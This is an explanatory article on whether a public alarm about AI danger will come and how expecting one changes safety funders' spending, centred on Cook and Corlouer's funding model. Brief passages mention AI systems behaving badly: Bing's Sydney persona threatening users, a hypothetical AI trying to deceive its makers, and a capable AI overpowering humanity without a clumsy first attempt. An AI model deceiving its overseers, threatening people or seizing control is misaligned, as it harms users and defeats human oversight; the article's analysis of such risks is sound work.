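# How an expected public alarm about AI danger changes research spending and competition

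## What a public alarm about AI danger is, and whether one can be expected

An AI alarm, often called a fire alarm, is a public event after which most relevant actors accept that danger from advanced AI is near, and know that the others accept it too. The term usually refers to danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers fear that AGI's makers could lose control of it, and for about a decade they have disagreed about whether there will be a clear public signal before that happens.

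The disagreement already matters in practice because people act on what they expect. A foundation that expects an alarm may save its money until politicians start to listen, or it may prepare by training researchers who will then be in demand. A company may hurry to be ahead when restrictions arrive, or it may put off slowing down until the alarm slows its rivals too. If the alarm comes, they will all have to choose again with different information and less time.

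A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could serve as an alarm. The 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a candidate. A candidate can fail, and an alarm could also begin without any incident, say with a laboratory result or a famous scientist's change of mind. (Political scientists use "fire alarm" for something else, a style of oversight in which lawmakers wait for outsiders to complain.)

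### The actors and their choices

A safety funder is a foundation, donor or public agency that pays for work to make AI less dangerous. It can divide its money between direct work, which lowers risk now but loses value as the technology changes, and research capacity, which is the people, skills, trust and organisations that make later safety work cheaper or better. AI companies choose between racing, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible, and pacing, which means developing them no faster than safety advances. A company may also respond to a rival's warning with pursuit, which means taking the warning as a sign that the technology works and speeding up its own research. Governments can fund research, regulate it or compete through national programmes. They often act only after a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes an issue up the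 political agenda.

An alarm's effect on these choices depends on when it comes, its lead time, its credibility and whether it creates common knowledge. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the arrival of the dangerous technology. A generation of researchers can be trained in ten years but not in six months. Credibility is a problem because the people best placed to give a warning often have something to gain from it. For example, a company that calls its own product dangerous may be advertising. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

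The timing of an alarm is easiest to describe with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 5% a year. The average wait is then twenty years, and there is a 60% chance that the first ten years pass without an alarm. If they do, the average remaining wait is still twenty years.

Lead time matters so much because each additional dollar spent in the same period achieves less than the one before. If a year's results grow with the square root of that year's spending, $4 million spent in one year produces two units of progress, while the same amount spread evenly over four years produces four. Money saved for a late alarm has to be spent quickly, so it achieves less than it would if spread over more years.

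An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no actor gains by departing alone. Suppose two AI companies earn 3 each if both pace and 1 each if both race, while a company that races against a pacing rival earns 4 and leaves the rival nothing. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both pace. Now suppose both learn of a danger that cuts the lone racer's earnings from 4 to 2. Pacing together becomes an equilibrium, because a company that broke away would earn 2 instead of 3. Racing together also remains an equilibrium, because a company that paced alone would earn nothing. A company that learns of the danger but believes its rival has not will therefore keep racing, since it expects the rival to race. This is the main reason it matters whether an alarm is common knowledge or merely convincing.

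### The smoke-filled room

The idea that alarms work through common knowledge draws on a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke. When three unsuspecting students sat together, five groups out of eight neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, only 10% responded. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to respond as students who sat alone, and had acted independently, someone would have responded in about 98% of the groups.

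One explanation for the experiment's result is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky over what may be nothing, so each person stays calm and sees others staying calm for the same reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky based the argument of his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on this experiment, and AI alarms got their name from that argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

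Yudkowsky argues that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. He says people leave anyway because, once the alarm rings, everyone knows at once that leaving will not look foolish. If so, fear of embarrassment keeps people in a smoky room when no alarm has rung, and they mistake that fear for uncertainty about the fire. He sees people who put off work on AGI safety until AGI is closer as being in the same position, waiting for an alarm despite the smoke.

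Yudkowsky argues that there will be no alarm, because every sign of AGI will be open to dispute. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. If the people at the front of a field could not see a breakthrough coming, people further from the work could not either. Milestones do not settle the matter. When a computer beats the world chess champion, observers learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that chess was easier than they thought, and they can argue indefinitely over how much of each. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the last one, because the hazard rate is constant, so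 there is no warning that the 1 is about to come up.

Some of this evidence is thin. Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and two cases cannot show how often inventors are taken by surprise. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of AI researchers whose answers varied greatly with the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* within 121 years. Another reader suggested a more mundane explanation than social pressure: the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly hard jobs, then pushed the last date out to stay consistent. Either way, the forecasts look poor, and the argument depends mainly on that.

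The essay also draws on MIRI's experience with donors. In its lean early years, people who had donated last year tended to donate again, while people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate next year. Yudkowsky expects anyone who defers safety work until an alarm to keep deferring it in the same way. And if an alarm did produce general agreement, the cause would have many supporters, so help from those who had waited would be least valuable. This last point doesn't depend on his other claims, because it assumes that the alarm comes.

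### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the survey that Yudkowsky cites, answered at length on the site of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace (2021) accepted, at least tentatively, that fear of looking afraid suppresses caution, and was agnostic on whether an alarm would come, but she disputed that anyone needs one.

Grace pointed out that real fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky credits them with. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and the person surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. Where alarms do empty buildings, as in schools and dormitories, Grace suspects that authority is much of the reason. Someone decided long ago that everybody must leave when the bell rings, so people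 who leave are obeying a rule, and their leaving doesn't show whether they are afraid.

In her own account, concern builds like a ratchet. In a possible fire, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each person who leaves makes leaving less embarrassing for the next. Embarrassment slows the process, but worry about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering spread in roughly this way, and she knows of no single event that convinced everyone. On this model, people choose at what point in a gradual escalation to act, and the sensible correction is to be somewhat more cautious than the people around them.

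Grace also questioned whether the experiment shows a fear of embarrassment. The students who stayed put told Latané and Darley that they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two supposed that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people were slower to respond to an emergency that others also knew about, even when those others could not see how they responded. Embarrassment does not explain that result very well. Grace adds that the groups were not obviously the ones in error, since there was no fire.

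Later research narrows the lesson further. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of how witnesses intervened in that police killing, cites a meta-analysis which found that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. It also cites camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public aggression and violence. Anyone can recognise those emergencies, whereas smoke from a vent is ambiguous, as the signs of danger from AI have been so far. The psychology therefore supports Yudkowsky while the danger remains arguable, but suggests that people would act once it was plain. Bystander research cannot establish whether the danger from AI will become plain in time.

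The years since 2017 offer a better test, and Yudkowsky has been right about capability milestones. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent: playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test (in which a machine must pass for human in conversation), creating art, and driving cars. AI has now done all of them, and none led to wide agreement that AGI was close. The explainer suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could count as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it meant. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and people continued to argue about whether AGI was close.

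But Yudkowsky also predicted that heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against such fears when the last piece of the technology was almost in place. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT's release six months earlier surely helped, as did the well-known scientists who had already voiced the worry publicly. This looks much more like Grace's ratchet than like people waiting for an alarm before they act.

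Grace's reply is weak on speed. A ratchet that takes fifteen years is little use if the technology takes five, and she concedes that ordinary discussion is not obviously up to the challenge. Her most useful suggestion may be that fire alarms are things people build. People chose how much smoke should set off the siren and wrote the rule about leaving at a time when they could be careful without embarrassment. A government or a group of companies could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance how they will respond to a given test result.

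Some researchers on AI governance have since adopted a term that suits the gradual picture. A "risk awareness moment" is the point at which an audience becomes worried enough about extreme AI risks that drastic measures are possible, though not guaranteed. The term does not specify what caused the worry or how quickly it grew. It always refers to a particular audience. An agreement among AI companies may need only their leaders to be worried, while a national law needs officials and perhaps voters. An alarm in the full sense is a risk awareness moment shared by nearly all the audiences, each of which can see that the others are worried too.

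### Would anyone recognise a warning shot?

Many people unmoved by theoretical arguments say they would change their minds after a warning shot, such as an AI that tried to deceive its makers and failed. One argument for expecting several is that weak systems should try and fail many times before a capable one succeeds. The essayist Gwern objects in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

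Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so users treated them as a joke and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Gwern argues that early misbehaviour will generally look like this, because a system too weak to do harm is also too weak to look frightening. People can take a near miss as proof that disaster was close or that the danger was overblown, and those with a reason to continue will choose the more comfortable interpretation. Researchers who study industrial accidents call the resulting habit "normalisation of deviance", in which staff stop seeing a recurring fault as a fault because nothing terrible has followed from it.

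Using "warning shot" for the incident and "alarm" for the response avoids the charge of circularity, that people are promising to be convinced by whatever event convinces them. How often one leads to the other is then a factual question. Gwern argues that warning shots seldom lead to alarm, but the evidence for this has two gaps. Accident reports are full of ignored warnings partly because there was no accident to investigate when people heeded the warnings. And Sydney hurt nobody, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that had killed some of them.

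Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discussed the deadlier case in August 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that an AI able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt. A visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon, AI companies might reply that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

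Yudkowsky and Soares also do not trust institutions to respond well to shocks. As of August 2025, experiments that make viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted around the world, even though researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials had already wanted to. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concludes that a shock benefits those who already have a plan, so preparation has to come first.

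That is a good reason to prepare but a weaker reason to be pessimistic. COVID-19 is an imperfect comparison because it is still unsettled whether a laboratory caused it, and a disaster that investigators could trace to an AI might have a different effect. The Iraq example even shows that a government can take drastic action against a target only weakly connected to the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to bring about a ban on superintelligence. They also describe the world's reaction to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug, but they wrote that before the incidents of 2026.

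Another page of the supplement, *The Lemoine Effect*, gives a reason why alarms might become harder to raise over time. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed after claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to the argument, the most easily alarmed person always speaks up first, and too early, so others correctly dismiss the claim. By the time the technology has advanced enough to make the claim true, everyone associates it with cranks.

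Grace's ratchet works in the opposite direction, with each person who worries early making it easier for the next to do so. Both accounts rest on anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, though the answer would help a funder decide whether to pay for public warnings now. Perhaps an early warning helps later ones if events soon confirm it, and hurts them if people remember it mainly as silly.

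### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have estimated the probability of AI disasters more often than the probability of alarms. In late 2021, the author of an early list of alarm scenarios gave probabilities for each, calling them guesses. He or she gave a 30% chance that misbehaving AI assistants would alarm the great majority of AI researchers, and another 30% that several such scandals would make news without alarming that many. For self-spreading malicious software, the guesses were 10% for an alarm and 60% for major damage that people would not blame on AI. These numbers deserve little weight now, but the author estimated the incident and the response separately, which most later forecasters do not.

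The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If the risk were constant, those answers would imply yearly chances of about 4% and 5%, but it is unlikely to be constant while AI is changing this fast. For larger disasters, *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a collection of odds from forecasting sites, recorded a 44% chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. Smaller incidents are already common. One extrapolation from the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, projects that the yearly count will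 grow six- to elevenfold by 2030, though some of any such growth will come from people reporting more.

A market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, covered the alarm more directly. It was to resolve "yes" if a single event made more than two major AI developers sharply change direction and put substantially more effort into alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In late 2025, with about a year to run, traders put the chance at 18%. That is several times the yearly rate that the 2026 survey implies for a deadly or very costly event. Small markets are noisy, and the two groups of forecasters differ, but the figures are consistent if an event that kills nobody could still alarm companies. Neither forecast covers lead time, which determines whether money that a funder saves until the alarm will still be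 useful.

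## How a possible alarm changes one funder's spending plan

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when a funder should spend or save, built for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. Adding an alarm to the model increased the amount that the funder should spend beforehand. Cook and Corlouer called this result unexpected, and a funder does seem to have a good reason to save until after an alarm, when it will know what AGI looks like and how much time is left. Whether the funder should in fact spend more beforehand depends mostly on how much money can achieve after an alarm, which is the weakest part of the model.

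### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder, who controls all the philanthropic money meant for AGI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, trained safety researchers and safe AI systems, so it mixes direct work with research capacity. An alternative version of the model separates the two. Influence is the funder's control over how other people develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or legislation.

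Let M be the funder's money in millions of dollars, R its stock of research and I its stock of influence. Let x and y be yearly spending on research and on influence. With the default values that Cook and Corlouer chose, the three stocks change over time as follows:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Savings earn a return r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The starting rate is high because it includes money from new donors as well as investment gains. The exponent 0.3 gives research spending diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending raises that year's research output by only 23%. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI technology changes. Influence decays much faster, with a half-life of under three years, because a company that the funder has cultivated may fall behind its competitors. The term I^0.3 reflects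 that existing influence makes further influence cheaper. The factor c represents competition from others who want to influence AI developers. It was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and it eventually falls to 0.02, when the same spending buys a fiftieth of what it did in 2015.

Research and influence together determine preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 · R^0.3 + 0.4 · I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Preparedness is a weighted combination of the stocks of research and influence, in which each can partly replace the other. With 100 units of each, preparedness is 100. With 150 units of research and 25 of influence, the ordinary weighted average is still 100, but preparedness is only about 82. A funder with excellent research but no way of getting companies to use it is therefore poorly prepared.

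The chance that AGI goes well, Q, follows a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched letter S:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%, and l sets how steep the curve is. More preparedness raises a funder's chance of success most when the funder is close to S₀, and only a little when it is far below or above.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder averages over the possible dates. If p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, the quantity to maximise is

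U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor reduces the weight of later years by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might make the work useless first. Cook and Corlouer call U utility, and it is a little lower than the plain probability of success. (Their technical section misprints two of these formulas. It omits the division in the logistic curve, and it has a sign that would make influence grow by itself instead of decaying.)

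Under the best plan, one more dollar spent on research or influence would raise utility as much as one more dollar saved. Let v be the utility gained from one more unit of research, and m the utility gained from one more million dollars of savings. Research spending, x, is then right when 0.3 · v · x^(−0.7) = m, and a similar condition holds for influence. A computer searches for a plan that meets both conditions at every date, but it sometimes finds one that is better than similar plans without being the best overall. Money left over when AGI arrives adds no utility.

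### Spending rates without an alarm

Cook and Corlouer solved the model without the alarm for three sets of AGI dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
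| 10% (medium) | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| 4% (hard) | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

They estimated that safety funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so every entry in the table was a recommendation to spend more. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised utility by 39% in the medium case with a median date of 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a median date of 2050.

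Greater difficulty calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if AGI is decades away. The logistic curve probably explains this. A poorly prepared funder with decades left can let its savings grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with eight years doesn't have time to do that.

The size of the budget has a similar effect. With the assumed starting budget of $4 billion, utility was 0.317. It rose to 0.386 with $6 billion and to 0.668 with $40 billion. A richer funder should also spend a larger *share* of its money each year, because it can go straight to the steep part of the curve.

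### Adding the alarm

When the alarm occurs, the funder learns that AGI will arrive in exactly T years. This is much weaker than a full alarm, because only the funder responds. No company slows down, no government steps in and no new donors appear.

Once the alarm sounds, the funder can spend only a fraction f of its remaining money before AGI arrives, and it does so at a constant rate of fM/T a year. Research and influence stop decaying, and spending has different returns. For research the new equation is

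dR/dt = x^0.05 · R^0.3

and influence grows in the same way, with an exponent of 0.1 on spending and the same adjustment for competition.

Cook and Corlouer set T at half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years. To get this estimate, they imagined that the leading company had built AGI and was holding it back as unsafe, then guessed how far behind a less careful rival would be. They set f at 10%, with a range from 1% to 50%, because the funder might doubt the alarm, be unable to sell its assets in time, or find that payments take too long.

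Donors can have difficulty selling their assets. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away shares worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 flotation price, and many charities hope its employees will give too. But many of those employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). An alarm in January would come before most of that money was available. It might also lower the price of AI shares just when donors needed to sell them.

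The exponent of 0.05 is low because Cook and Corlouer expected money to matter very little for research by then. Perhaps only a few people inside one company would have the access and skill to contribute, and they would have to solve the hardest problems one after another. Panic could waste effort, and people who believed AGI was months away might care less about pay. They also list reasons to expect the opposite. The nature of AGI would be clearer, people would work harder, and a funder that had prepared a plan could carry it out.

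An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months raised utility by 36% relative to having no alarm. One that let it spend 20% over a year raised utility by 56%. If the runs started from the standard utility of 0.317, the shorter alarm raised it to about 0.43 and the longer one to about 0.49. The six-month alarm raised utility more than a 50% larger budget did, which raised it by 22%.

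### Where the gain comes from

The research equation has an exact solution, so it is easy to check what the funder gets for its money. If R is the stock when the alarm sounds, the stock when AGI arrives satisfies

(new stock)^0.7 = R^0.7 + 0.7 · x^0.05 · T

Suppose the funder still has $4 billion. It can spend a tenth, or $400 million, and half of that goes to research. Spending $200 million in six months is a yearly rate of $400 million, so x is 400 and x^0.05 is about 1.35. If the research stock R is 100, an illustrative figure, then R^0.7 is 25.12. The spending raises R^0.7 by 0.47 to 25.59, which makes the new stock about 102.7. The next table changes one input at a time.

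| Case | Research spending after the alarm | Lead time | Stock at the alarm | Gain in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $200 million | 6 months | 100 | 2.7 |
| Ten times the money | $2 billion | 6 months | 100 | 3.0 |
| Almost no money | 50 cents | 6 months | 100 | 1.0 |
| Twice the lead time | $200 million | 12 months | 100 | 5.2 |
| Twice the earlier research | $200 million | 6 months | 200 | 3.3 |

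Fifty cents could not buy more than a third of the results of a $200 million research programme. The equation implies that it could because, with an exponent as low as 0.05, results depend very little on the amount spent. Influence depends slightly more on spending, but spending ten times as much still increases it by only about a quarter.

So the 36% gain comes mainly from having more time. The result for the longer alarm also suggests this, since spending 20% over a year is the same yearly rate as spending 10% over six months. There may also be some double counting. When a user switches the alarm on, the model's dates become dates for the alarm, and AGI follows T years later. Unless the user makes those dates earlier to compensate, the funder gets an extra six months before AGI as well as a warning.

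A gain of 2.7 on a stock of 100 raises utility by a third because the logistic curve depends on absolute units of preparedness. At the default steepness of 0.15, about three more units raise the chance of success from 32% to 43%. If the true stock is smaller, it would grow by a larger proportion, for example from 10 to 11.4.

Cook and Corlouer speculate that an alarm raises spending before it sounds because it works like a larger starting budget. The slope of the logistic curve, l · Q · (1 − Q), supports this explanation. If late work is going to lift the chance of success from 10% to 15%, each further unit of preparedness raises that chance by 42% more than it would have at 10%. Earlier work therefore becomes more valuable because later work will add to it.

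The equations contain two further reasons for this result, which the paper does not give as explanations. First, of every dollar the funder still has when the alarm sounds, 90 cents will go unspent before AGI arrives, and the other 10 cents will achieve little. Second, earlier research makes late research more productive through the term R^0.3. In the table, doubling the stock of research beforehand raises the late gain from 2.7 to 3.3, while ten times the money raises it only to 3.0. A funder in this position should therefore spend early.

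### Dollars or millions of dollars?

The economist Phil Trammell read the model soon after it appeared and thought its mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. His main example was that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on whether the user counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars. This must be an error, because the choice of unit should not change the relative value.

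The lower exponent after the alarm was supposed to make late spending less productive, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on the unit used to count spending. Leaving aside the existing research stock, yearly spending of x produces x^0.3 before the alarm and x^0.05 after it, a ratio of x^0.25. For spending of $100 million a year, counted in millions, x is 100 and the ratio is about 3, so money achieves about three times as much before the alarm. Counted in single dollars, x is 100 million and the ratio is 100. Counted in billions, x is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.56, so the same money achieves more after the alarm.

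Cook conceded the error but thought the main results were safe. The spending rates in the first table assume no spending after an alarm, so they don't involve the comparison. And because the model counts in millions and starts with thousands of them, the low exponent at least has an effect in the intended direction. For a future version, he proposed keeping the exponent at 0.3 after the alarm and multiplying the result by a constant, k, so that the ratio would be the same in every unit. In a later comment he described the alarm calculation as "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed results with a corrected method.

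His defence works for the first table, but not for the gains of 36% and 56% or the finding that an alarm should raise earlier spending, because those results all come from runs with the alarm switched on. Getting the direction of the effect right is also not enough, since ratios of 3 and 100 both favour spending early but would lead to very different plans.

The correction could reverse the finding. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the money doubles the output of late research, whatever the value of k, compared with a 12% increase under the original equation. Savings would be worth more when the alarm came, so the funder would have more reason to keep them. Cook accepted something close to this in the same exchange, writing that if there will be many good opportunities to spend after an alarm, the rates calculated without one are probably too high.

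### A simulation with uncertain inputs

A month after publication, Cook and Corlouer added a simulation that drew nearly all its inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, including investment returns that could be negative. The simulation allowed for spending after an alarm but kept the returns to spending the same before and after it, which largely avoids Trammell's objection.

Among plans that spend a fixed share of the money every year, the best share was 4–6%. Among plans that could change the share once, in 2030, the best spent about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. According to the note accompanying the simulation, these rates would probably be higher if there were no spending after an alarm. So in this simulation the alarm is a reason to spend less beforehand, which is the opposite of the result in the main model.

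The two results are compatible. Expecting an alarm is a reason to save if money can still hire good people and pay for useful work afterward. If money can buy almost nothing by then, the funder should build up its research and influence beforehand. Cook and Corlouer's guess that money will matter little seems reasonable for an alarm six months before AGI, but it would be much too pessimistic for one five years before.

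The simulation's rates are far below most of those in the first table, partly because it uses the same fixed share for every possible AGI date. A funder who becomes convinced that AGI is near can change that share. The simulation also used few samples, so the difference between 4% and 6% means little. Its best rates are still above the 3% or less that funders were spending in 2022, but the case for a large increase is weaker than the first table suggests.

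### What the model leaves out

Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. He thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget, but a funder who controls only part of it has to consider that other donors may spend less when that funder spends more. That turns the problem into a game, and his own work on such games had led him to different conclusions about timing. Cook replied that safety funders share a goal and so behave enough like one actor. He also guessed that their work does little to change how AI companies behave. The assumption that funders behave like one actor was easier to accept in 2022, when two fortunes supplied most of the money, than it will be if thousands of newly rich AI employees start giving.

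The model also leaves out false alarms. The fraction f allows for a funder that doubts a genuine alarm, but in the model AGI always follows an alarm. In reality, a funder may respond to several alarms that turn out to be false. After three of them, a funder that spends 10% of its remaining money each time still has 73% left, while one that spends half has 12.5%. A funder that plans to spend a large share of its money on each response therefore needs a much more reliable alarm than one that plans to spend a small share.

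Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it ignores outside research. Universities and companies also study AI safety, but in the model the funder's stock of research grows only through its own spending. They argue that the omission is harmless if outsiders do little research, and that the funder's timing hardly matters if they do a great deal, but most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes.

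A more serious omission, at least for a study of alarms, is any way for the funder to change when AGI arrives. They thought funders had too little power to delay AGI for this to matter much, especially if it was coming soon. But in the worked example, doubling the lead time nearly doubles the gain, while ten times the money adds little. If the funder could use influence to persuade companies to wait another six months after the alarm, that might well be its most valuable purchase. They suggest making the length of the alarm depend on influence, and expect this to shift spending towards influence.

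The model also gives no value to money left over after AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate model of donor spending, in which the donor wants to survive AGI with as much money as possible to spend on whatever good uses then exist. Every dollar of safety research therefore has a cost in that model, even if AGI goes well. Cook thinks money will most likely be useless by then and favours faster giving. The two models make different assumptions about the world after AGI, and better mathematics won't settle which is right.

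### The inputs are from 2022

Cook and Corlouer invited users to enter their own numbers, and users could disagree about many of the roughly 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

Several of the paper's assumptions are now out of date. The starting budget of $4 billion was a rough share of the $32.3 billion held by donors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. More than half of that $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after the paper came out. Spending has also changed. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Now called Coefficient Giving, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training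 of new researchers in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that for 2026 it expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI grants, plus more from dozens of other funders.

The expected date of AGI has moved even more. In October 2022 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2040. By mid-2026 it was November 2030. That is about four years away, while the shortest median in Cook and Corlouer's table was eight years from publication. Under their model, a funder who accepts the new forecast should probably spend much faster than one who accepted the old one, but finding the exact rate would require a new calculation with today's budgets.

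A funder that wants to spend faster may find it difficult. When the model appeared, some readers doubted that safety funders could spend 30% of their money in a year without backing bad projects and earning a reputation for waste. In the model, there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. But according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Coefficient Giving staff, many important gaps have attracted no good applications. Grantmakers have to identify the missing work and find people to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applicants. A funder that waits for an alarm before hiring those grantmakers will probably find that f is small.

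## Whether to build research capacity before an alarm

A funder can build research capacity before an alarm by hiring grantmakers, training researchers, or earning the trust of officials. It could instead pay for direct work, such as safety tests on current AI systems, or save its money until the alarm. Direct work helps even if no alarm comes, while capacity is most useful when many people suddenly want it.

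### A break-even probability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dollar of direct work yields 1 unit of benefit whether or not an alarm comes. A dollar spent on research capacity yields 4 units if an alarm comes in time to use it, and nothing otherwise. A saved dollar yields 0.5 units in either case. If p is the probability of a timely alarm, capacity yields 4p on average, so it beats direct work when p is above 25%.

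Trained people can still do useful work if no alarm comes. If capacity is worth 0.4 in that case, its average yield is 4p + 0.4(1 − p), which beats direct work when p is above one sixth.

| Chance of a timely alarm | Direct work | Capacity, worth 0 without an alarm | Capacity, worth 0.4 without an alarm | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
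| 30% | 1 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 0.5 |

An alarm can easily come at the wrong time. Suppose its hazard rate is 5% a year, AGI is ten years away, training people takes three years, and they need at least two years between the alarm and AGI to achieve much. The alarm then has to come between the end of the third year and the end of the eighth, which has only a 19% chance of happening. In this example, the choice between capacity and direct work depends on what the trained people could do if the alarm never came.

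These thresholds apply to the next dollar. Because of diminishing returns, a funder with a large budget would normally pay for some of each.

### How capacity grows while direct work decays

Cook and Corlouer built a second model around the choice between capacity and direct work. It replaces the separate stocks of their main spending model with a stock K of capacity, which here includes money, and a stock C of direct work. Each year the funder converts an amount x of its capacity into direct work, which they call "crunching":

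dK/dt = rK − x

dC/dt = c · x^0.3 − 0.5C

Capacity grows at a rate r, which starts at 40% a year and falls towards 20%. The exponent of 0.3 and the competition factor c are as in the main model, except that c never falls below 0.5, because some direct work, such as adding safety features to existing systems, faces little competition. The last term makes direct work lose value quickly. (The paper states that 37% of it is still useful after a year. At a rate of 0.5 the correct share is 61%, and 37% is what remains after two years.)

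As before, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, but it now depends only on direct work. If a funder used half its capacity for a year and AGI then arrived, the chance of success would be 50% in the easy case, 25% in the medium case and 10% in the hard case.

With these inputs, capacity left alone for five years grows about fivefold, while direct work done today keeps only 8% of its value. Because of diminishing returns, five times the capacity produces only about 1.6 times as much direct work in a year, but that is still about twenty times what would remain of a year's work done now. The funder should therefore do most of its direct work later if AGI is five years away, though a funder that waits will have done very little if AGI arrives next year.

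In the early years, the best plan converts at most about 3% of capacity a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. The heaviest conversion begins after the single most likely date for AGI, which comes well before the median because Cook and Corlouer's curves have a long tail of late dates. Their inputs imply a most likely date of about 2024 for the 2030 median, 2027 for the 2040 median and 2033 for the 2050 median.

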